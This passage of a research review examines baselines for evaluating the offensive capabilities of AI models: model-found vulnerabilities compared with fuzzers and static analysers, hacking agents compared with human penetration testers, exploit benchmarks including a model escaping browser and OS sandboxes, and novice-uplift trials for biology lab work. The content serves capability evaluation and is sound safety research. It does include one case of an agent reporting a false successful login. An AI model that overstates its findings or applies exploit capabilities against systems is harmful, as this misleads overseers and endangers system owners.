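Even where the earlier fuzzing was thorough, the comparison favors the model, because developers have already fixed the bugs the fuzzer found. Suppose a program started with 100 bugs, and developers fixed the 60 that a fuzzer found. A model would have found 50 of the original 100, including 30 of those the fuzzer found. Today it would find the other 20, all of which years of fuzzing had missed. The model would look far better than the fuzzer, even though the fuzzer found more of the original bugs.

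Comparing a model with earlier fuzzing therefore shows that the model finds bugs that fuzzers missed, but not which bugs a fuzzer would catch and the model would miss. It also doesn't show what more fuzzing would find for the same money. More fuzzing on the same harnesses would probably find little, because each further bug takes much more fuzzing than the last. But new harnesses or better seeds could let the fuzzer reach new code.

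### The curl test

A test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, had the same limitation. Curl has more than twenty billion installations, and its developers have fuzzed it and checked it with static analysers for years. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation, but Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes that his access never arrived. Someone who already had the model instead scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code for him and sent him a report.

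The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Curl's security team studied them for several hours and accepted one, with a low severity rating. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The fifth was an ordinary bug with no security impact. The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false positives.

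Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools curl had used before. But he also concluded that AI-powered analysers are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools such as AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, probably a dozen or more of them for confirmed vulnerabilities.

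The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. Mythos Preview was used last, after the other AI tools had found the easier bugs, and Stenberg himself calls its smaller haul "only natural". He also had only one scan and didn't know how much computing it had used. According to the report, the model read files and then checked each suspected bug by rereading the source code, whereas in Anthropic's own procedure many copies of the model also run the program. A commenter suggested trying Mythos Preview on an older version of curl, which would have allowed a like-for-like comparison, but Stenberg left that to others.

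The second conclusion has better support, because curl's fuzzers and static analysers ran throughout and still missed hundreds of bugs that the AI tools found. This evidence also comes from running tools one after another on code that people kept fixing, so it can't show which of curl's older bugs an AI tool would have missed. But it does show, in a comparison close to the one Khlaaf asked for, that a very well-tested project can gain a lot by adding AI to its conventional tools.

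Stenberg's explanation of the difference fits the FFmpeg case. AI tools can detect when code contradicts its comments, breaks the rules of a network protocol or misuses another library. They can also check code for platforms on which the developers cannot run their analysers. Tests that look only for crashes catch few of these problems. However, Stenberg had not seen an AI tool report a fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of familiar errors.

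### What models miss among flaws that fuzzers found

Researchers can learn what models miss by testing whether they find vulnerabilities that fuzzers have already found. Wang and colleagues' CyberGym does this with 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had discovered in 188 projects. The model gets the faulty code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one.

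The best result in the study was 22%, by GPT-5. The models also found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, but they missed most of the ones that fuzzers had found, even when given a description. Newer models are much stronger. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the benchmarks that Carlini and colleagues used, so they had turned to searching for unknown flaws.

CyberGym compares AI agents with one another. A fuzzer found all the vulnerabilities in the benchmark, so it would score 100%, but it had years to find them and the agents did not.

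*SWE-Test* (2026) used a similar design, but its targets were branches in code instead of bugs. The researchers ran a fuzzer on 22 C and C++ programs and selected deep branches that it had reached. Agents then had to supply an input that would reach each branch. With feedback from running the program, the best of 15 combinations of model and software reached 55% of the branches. This design favors the fuzzer, because it had already reached every target, whereas a search for new flaws in old code has the opposite bias. Most branches also contain no bug, so failing to reach one may not matter.

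*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) gave three Claude models 77 harnesses from programs with at least one confirmed bug. The models had up to half an hour on each and got credit for any crash they could reproduce. Opus 4.8 crashed 60, Sonnet 4.6 crashed 50 and Haiku 4.5 crashed 35. There were 13 harnesses that no model crashed.

The benchmark doesn't compare the models with a fuzzer, and its rules prohibit the models from fuzzing the program under test. Sheng and colleagues banned fuzzing so that scores would reflect how well a model understood the code rather than how long it had fuzzed. The ban makes sense for measuring understanding, but a real attacker can use a model and a fuzzer together, so the scores may understate what someone with the model could do.

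Their data give a small hint about what models miss. Five of the 77 bugs came from OSS-Fuzz reports, one in the library assimp and four in libxml2. Of these five, Opus 4.8 crashed only the assimp program, although it crashed 59 of the other 72. All four misses were in libxml2, so the result may have more to do with that library than with fuzzers, but it is what one would expect if models and fuzzers were good at different bugs.

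### Gondar against Jazzer

In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Gondar, their own system of language-model agents, with Jazzer, the leading fuzzer for Java, on the same flaws. An early version of Gondar was part of the winning entry in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

Most of the flaws in their test were not memory errors. They involved sinks, which are operations that become dangerous when they receive an attacker's data, such as running a command or opening a file. Gondar works in four stages:

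1. It uses CodeQL's definitions to list every sink in the program. Simple checks and a model then discard those that look harmless.
2. One agent reads the code between the program's entry point and a sink, and writes inputs meant to reach that sink.
3. Another agent takes an input that reached the sink and modifies it until it sets off one of Jazzer's detectors, which proves the flaw is real.
4. Jazzer runs the whole time. It mutates the agents' inputs, including their failures, and passes back any input that reaches a sink.

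The targets were 54 flaws in 22 open-source projects. Nineteen were publicly known vulnerabilities, 20 came from the DARPA contest, and the researchers planted the other 15. The costs below cover all 53 harnesses.

| System | Advance information | Flaws triggered (of 54) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 processor cores for 12 hours per harness | None | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours per harness | None | 8 | $3,264 |
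| Jazzer, steered towards the flaws | Location | 12 | $98 |
| Simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, no fuzzer | Location and type | 16 | $117 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | Type | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | Type | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Type | 41 | $3,051 |

The larger Jazzer run used about 33 times as much processor time as the smaller one and triggered no additional flaws. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that half the targets had reached 95% of their final code coverage within 15 minutes. The larger run never reached the sink for 25 of the flaws, and for another 21 it reached the sink but could not produce an input that did harm there. This is direct evidence on whether more fuzzing finds more flaws, a question that the history of OSS-Fuzz leaves open, but it covers only one fuzzer and one set of Java programs.

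The results were much closer between a model alone and a fuzzer alone. When both were given the locations of the flaws, the simple agent triggered 16 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 with a cheaper model, while Jazzer triggered 12. Only Gondar, which includes Jazzer, did far better than Jazzer alone. The models tested were mostly from 2025, and a newer one might do much better by itself.

Fleischer and colleagues also removed parts of the GPT-5 version to see which ones mattered. Without the agent that tries to trigger a flaw once a sink is reached, Gondar triggered 18 flaws instead of 37. Without the agent that looks for ways to reach sinks, it reached 29 sinks instead of 42. Seven flaws turned up only when the agents and the fuzzer exchanged inputs.

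One of these was in Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The agent identified the kind of archive file the attack needed and produced one that was almost right. Jazzer then tried many small variations until one worked. Team Atlanta concludes that models and fuzzers are complementary, because models are good at structure and intent and fuzzers can try millions of variations.

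Some features of the test favoured Gondar. Its developers built the benchmark and gave it the type of flaw to look for in each project, information that plain Jazzer did not have. Jazzer's seeds, the example files a fuzzer starts from, probably mattered more. Jazzer used existing OSS-Fuzz seeds where there were any, and otherwise started with none. Of the 35 flaws that Gondar triggered and Jazzer missed, 27 needed a strict or complex input format, such as a ZIP archive or an XML document. A competent person setting up the fuzzer would have supplied a few valid files. These might have helped Jazzer reach more sinks, but perhaps not trigger many more flaws, because its mutations often broke the format. Better seeds might narrow the gap between Jazzer's 8 flaws and Gondar's 41, but are unlikely to close it.

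The test also suggests that a fuzzer arm costs little. Fleischer and colleagues priced a processor-hour at about five cents. At that rate, running a fuzzer for a day on one processor for each of Anthropic's 7,000 entry points would cost about $8,600. Doing the same for the 77 harnesses in FuzzingBrain-Bench would cost about $95, half of what Sheng and colleagues spent running Opus 4.8.

The ranking of tools can change with the program tested. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) gave a model-based testing system and OSS-Fuzz three hours each on a set of libraries. The model-based system covered more code in most of them, but OSS-Fuzz covered more in the database library sqlite3 and the image library libpng. Both contain many branches for handling malformed input, which random mutation produces. The study measured coverage, not vulnerabilities, and three hours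 is short for a fuzzer. But it supports Böhme's suggestion to map where each tool works well instead of naming one winner.

Newer systems combine language models with fuzzers. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which agents pick out suspicious points in the code and a fuzzer tests them. It found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered, and maintainers confirmed 26 of them. Evaluators measuring how dangerous a model is should therefore also test it with a fuzzer, because a capable attacker would use the two together.

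### Comparisons with static analysers

Gondar's first stage does the same job as a static analyser, so Fleischer and colleagues could compare it with CodeQL and SpotBugs, a widely used bug finder for Java. The programs contained 8,262 sinks, of which 54 were exploitable.

| Tool | Exploitable sinks flagged | Harmless sinks flagged | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 14 | 215 | 25.9% | 6.1% | $1 |
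| SpotBugs | 20 | 244 | 37.0% | 7.6% | $1 |
| Gondar's filter with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51 | 273 | 94.4% | 15.7% | $41 |
| Gondar's filter with GPT-5 | 52 | 331 | 96.3% | 13.6% | $353 |

The filter with GPT-5 had much higher recall than CodeQL without flagging sinks indiscriminately. It wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless sinks, against 2.6% for CodeQL. About six out of seven of its flags were still wrong, so it is useful mainly because later stages check each flag by running the program.

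CodeQL was at a disadvantage here. Its standard taint rules track data only from certain sources, such as a network connection, and in this test the attacker's data came in through a fuzzing harness, which may not count as one. Fleischer and colleagues gave this as a reason for not using CodeQL's filtering inside Gondar, but they still used the standard rules for the comparison. Someone who knew CodeQL well could have configured it to treat the harness as a source, and it would probably have found more.

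*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) presents an open-source system of the same name as an answer to the false alarms of static analysers and the limits of fuzzers. The system flagged 190 possible vulnerabilities in eight projects and reproduced 144 of them by automatically writing and running test attacks. Korda and Evron did not run a static analyser or a fuzzer on the same code for comparison.

A fuzzer would have been little use for the largest group, 29 cases of missing or faulty permission checks, because such flaws don't cause crashes. But the list also includes flaws such as path traversal and SQL injection, which are standard targets for taint analysis, so CodeQL or Semgrep might have found some of those. The results also varied greatly with the target. Two workflow-automation platforms accounted for 113 of the 144 reproduced flaws. OpenSSL, which people have fuzzed and audited for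 years, accounted for one, although it was the most expensive project to scan.

De Wachter and colleagues ran Opengrep, a conventional analyser, and their own system on OpenSSL. Opengrep produced 554 warnings in about half a minute, and their system produced a ranked list of 139 entries in about five and a half minutes. Nobody checked how many entries in either list were real vulnerabilities, so the comparison covers only speed and volume.

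They also tested whether their small model could tell a vulnerable function from the same function after the fix. Given one of each, it would score the vulnerable one higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six other small models scored between 50% and 62%. These results are close to Tang and colleagues' results for static analysers. Small models are a poor guide to what the largest models can do, but the same test would be worth running on the largest ones. Neither Gondar's comparison with CodeQL nor the OpenAnt evaluation included repaired versions of the code.

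## When should a hacking agent be compared with a human professional?

A human professional is the right baseline for a hacking agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself) when conventional tools cannot finish the task alone. A fuzzer finds inputs that crash a program, and a static analyser flags possible flaws in code. Neither can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, move from one computer to the next or decide which data is worth stealing. Both would score zero on such tasks, so beating them would not show how capable the agent is.

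Until recently, skilled people did this work with standard tools, such as scanners that list the machines on a network and flag outdated software. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities*, a study for DSIT, the British government's technology department, expected companies that sell simulated attacks to keep relying on manual, specialised work until AI matured. A whole operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities.

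Some conventional tools exploit common flaws automatically, and an agent that only runs one of them adds little. The professional should therefore have the same tools as the agent, and ideally the evaluator would also test the tools on their own.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine with standard hacking tools, and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The agents used the same virtual machine.

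One agent was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system. Its supervising model sends out sub-agents to examine several targets at once, and another component checks their findings before submission. The researchers ran it with two different sets of models and counted only the first ten hours of each run. They scored every valid finding for severity and technical difficulty.

| Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
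|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 (100%) | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 (100%) | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 (100%) | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would still have come third by number of valid findings and second by severity alone.

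The agents' reports were wrong far more often than the professionals'. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 2 (about 3%) were invalid, compared with 2 of 11 from the mixed version of ARTEMIS and 5 of 11 from the GPT-5 version. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the website had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the paper's figure of $60 for a professional. The paper's summary is easy to misread on this point, because it reports the second place and also mentions that some versions cost $18 an hour. The $18 version used GPT-5 and came seventh. The $60 figure is based on an average American salary. The study paid its own testers up to $200 an hour, if they worked only the ten hours, and both versions were much cheaper than that. None of these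 figures includes the time staff spent checking reports.

People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of some Windows machines through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS missed this route because it struggles with graphical interfaces. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional missed because modern browsers refused to open its page. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty seems to have been noticing flaws rather than exploiting them.

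The software around the model mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex and none in CyAgent, a simpler research agent. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 only in CyAgent would have concluded that it was worse than every professional in the study.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, not ten hours. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so the test didn't measure whether anyone could avoid detection. Ten people and one run of each version of ARTEMIS are too few for a meaningful statistical test. The researchers didn't test a vulnerability scanner on its own, although the university's monthly scans had probably led to fixes for some of the easiest flaws. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to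 what agents can do now. The design is still worth copying, because people and agents worked on the same network with the same tools and nearly the same time limit.

Claims that compare hacking agents with professionals often aren't based on controlled comparisons. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) quotes a customer, the security company Palo Alto Networks, as estimating that frontier models did "a full year's worth of penetration testing effort" in under three weeks.

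### Human completion time as a baseline

Hiring professionals for every new model is expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead assigns each of its hacking tasks a human completion time, which it can reuse. It then runs a model on all the tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

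A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how fast it works. It depends on where the human completion times come from.

AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks. Measured times are the most trustworthy, but they depend on who is timed. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took an average of 3 hours on one challenge and experts took about 37 minutes. A model that solves it could therefore get credit for a three-hour task or a 37-minute one. Measured times can also be too short if evaluators leave out the people who gave up.

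For its other tasks, AISI uses experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. If every estimate were twice the true time, every model's horizon would be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the estimates for long tasks were too high, progress would look faster than it was, because only the newer models can do long tasks. This is a concern because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few measured times for them.

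Other human completion times come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into purpose-built systems to find a hidden piece of text. Some benchmarks use the time of the first team to solve a challenge. This is usually shorter than a typical expert would need, because it is the fastest result from many teams and several people may have worked together, so it makes the model's horizon look too short. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), the author agreed that this might help explain why the study's horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software work. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), a plan for a follow-up, proposed paying a security expert for time estimates and checking them against the competition times. Competition times can also be too long, because a team may work on other challenges first.

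Training websites can produce much larger errors in that direction. *AIRTBench* (2025) reports that people took an average of 41.6 hours on one fairly easy challenge, while AI models took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. For the hardest challenge, the human average was 2,439.9 hours, which would be more than 100 days of nonstop work. These figures greatly exaggerate AI's speed advantage because they probably include all the time between starting a challenge and submitting the answer.

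Even in a fair competition, whether an agent outperforms humans can depend on when they are compared. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an agent that entered an industrial security competition. The agent reached 10,000 points after 5.4 hours, almost ten minutes before the fastest human team and more than 100 minutes before the eventual winner. It briefly held first place but did not win.

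The comparison also depends on the model's budget. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to compare models over time. In other AISI tests, with a limit twenty times as high, an average run cost about $10. Eight hours of a professional's time would cost about $480 at the rate Lin and colleagues used, so the time horizon probably compares a model with a person who has a much larger budget.

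Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, so the tests can no longer show where such a model would start to fail.

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Success on these ranges is good evidence that an agent can link many steps together, but not that it could get past a professional security team.

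### The Firefox exploit benchmark

The 181 Firefox exploits that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview come from a test of exploiting known flaws, not finding new ones. Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, and asked it to build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The model had five attempts starting from each category, 250 in all. The target was an imitation of one part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally separates a hijacked web page from the rest of the computer or other extra defences.

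Anthropic later ran newer models on the same benchmark.

| Model | Working exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 |

The jump from 2 to 181 is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at this task. Other tests support this. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

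But almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, whichever crash the attempt started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, the share of attempts that produced a full exploit fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the results. Mythos Preview still made at least partial progress in most attempts. Across the two tests, it built working exploits from four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 did so from only one.

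The figure of 181 therefore mainly shows how reliably the model picks the most promising bugs and exploits them. That is still worrying, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works. But the number of bugs, four against one, is a better guide to the range of flaws each model could exploit.

The missing defences are another limit. Anthropic has since used ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine with several of the engine's defences switched on. Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 222 of 410 runs. This partly answers the objection, though the engine is only one part of the browser. Carlini and colleagues also describe one exploit by Mythos Preview that combined four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of both a browser and the operating system. This single example proves that the model can escape both sandboxes, but not how often it would succeed.

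The benchmark also had no human or automated-exploit baseline. Nobody gave professional exploit developers the same crashes and simplified browser, with a fixed number of hours to work. The missing defences would have made the task easier for them too. We don't know whether they would have needed an afternoon or a month, or whether an automatic tool could have exploited any of the bugs.

The available estimates of how long human professionals take are rough. Carlini and colleagues state, without giving a source, that a skilled researcher has historically needed "days to weeks" to turn a known flaw into an exploit. In a later Anthropic test on known flaws, Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. If the human estimate is right, the model is much faster.

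It is less clear how much cheaper the model is than a professional. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of about $2,000 per exploit for a set of Windows flaws. At $60 an hour, that would pay for about 33 hours of a professional's time. The model would save little money on an exploit that takes a person four days, but a lot on one that takes a month. Good exploit developers probably cost more than $60 an hour, which would increase the saving. Even a trial with five such developers would replace much of this guesswork.

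### When the attacker is a novice

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run for AISI at the research organisation RAND, that used people of similar skill without AI as the baseline. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, and a randomly chosen half had AI tools. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so the trial neither demonstrated a large effect nor ruled one out. Refusals may have reduced the benefit, since half the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer.

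The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025. RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that people without security expertise could now solve all the harder challenges with an agent such as Claude Code. In the earlier research, participants used the models as chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves.

When an agent does the hacking itself, the user's skill matters much less. A novice who can start the agent may be able to achieve much of what it can do on its own, so comparing the agent with professionals is also relevant to assessing what novices could do with it.

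## Does AI help laboratory novices more than internet search does?

In the largest public laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to finish a demanding set of biology tasks than novices with only the internet. But just 9 of the 153 participants finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Participants with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps, and newer models make fewer of the mistakes that misled those participants.

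### Why the comparison is with the internet

Biology has no close equivalent of a fuzzer, so a novice without AI relies on a search engine to find scientific papers, suppliers' manuals and video demonstrations. If the control group couldn't use these sources, information that the model merely repeats from them would be counted as a benefit of AI. An internet-only control group therefore tests the argument, familiar from the debate over open models, that the dangerous information was already online.

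Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on written biology tasks as an internet-only group. But a lack of practical skill may still stop an untrained person. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that such skill is one of the main barriers in biology, because biology needs no rare material comparable to the fuel of a nuclear weapon. Much of that skill, such as judging by sight whether cells are healthy, is tacit knowledge that people usually pick up through practice. Only a laboratory trial can show whether a model helps with this kind of skill.

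### How to build and police an internet-only control

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful example. The trial ran from June to August 2025 at the research nonprofit Active Site. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both AI and the internet, so it measured what AI adds to search rather than whether AI can replace it.

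To keep AI out of the control group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI-written summaries that search engines now show above their results. They did this on both the network and the laptops and phones they provided. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and software recorded what they looked at. Nobody in either group could email, message or post questions online, though they could read old forum posts. The researchers also banned homework, so that participants would learn only during the supervised sessions.

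The researchers couldn't monitor participants at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group said they had occasionally used AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The real number may be higher, since participants had a reason not to admit using AI. Any unreported use would have made the two groups look more alike.

The ban on asking for help makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because a real attacker could write to an expert under a pretext. A future trial could let both groups ask for help and still isolate the effect of AI.

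Before the random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using AI models. Two coordinators collected the participants' samples under code names and mixed the groups together, so the staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI. The analysts didn't know either until they had written their analysis code. The participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their motivation.

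### Four completions against five

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. After a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids, they had three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. A final task was to measure the quantity of RNA in a sample. The core tasks represent the skills someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial's main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three.

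The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The table gives success rates for everyone assigned to a group, including those who dropped out. A ratio above 1 favours AI.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
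| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The P values come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. For the main outcome, P = 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

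Fourteen participants with AI produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet-only group. But only four of the fourteen also completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine. As Active Site notes in its summary, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

The best evidence of uplift is in cell culture, the task of growing cells. The AI group succeeded more often, about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among people who met the trial's attendance requirements, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, though here it removed similar numbers, 13 from one group and 12 from the other. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely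 that at least one result would look significant by chance.

### Why the trial could have missed a doubling

With only four completions in the AI group and five in the internet search group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval for the absolute difference runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9.

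Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had only 73% power to detect even a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

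Given five completions in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the trial's significance test. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have 90% power to detect a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The lack of a significant difference therefore means only that the data are compatible with no uplift. To conclude that AI gave no meaningful help, the researchers would have needed an interval that excluded every increase large enough to matter, and theirs includes a doubling.

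The trial is evidence against a very large effect, including the one many experts expected. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would finish. That 15-point gap is more than twice the largest increase in the trial's confidence interval.

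The forecasters were wrong about the baseline too. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 30% for people with only the internet. If evaluators had relied on that estimate instead of running a control group, the AI group's 5.2% would have suggested that AI made people perform much worse.

When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable after a trial that could rule out only large effects.

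### Signs of help along the way

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The 95% credible interval for the ratio, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, so its result is better treated as an estimate to test in a new trial than as a confirmed finding.

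They also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. A larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last one in DNA assembly. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step of a task has already passed the earlier ones. A group that gets ahead at the start therefore tends to stay ahead.

A second analysis avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. For each task, it gave a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. The four milestones that the researchers registered in advance offer weaker support. The AI group was ahead on three and level on the fourth, virus production, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

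Part of AI's benefit was helping people get started. In the DNA task, people with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. An early start matters more if an attacker has more than eight weeks to work through the remaining steps.

### The Los Alamos pilot and the case for description

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

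| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better in all three rows, but even the largest gap, three against one, would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if AI made no difference. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the internet-only group had expert help as well as the internet.

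Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like this shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes participants make at each stage and how participants use the model. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Recording only passes and failures would have missed this. The observation also suggests a possible safeguard, in which models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating certain laboratory equipment.

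Romero-Severson and colleagues make a convincing case for collecting more than success rates, but not for giving up on comparison. Observers can see a model confuse someone without knowing whether that person would have done better with a search engine. They add that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. AI companies often need one to apply the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

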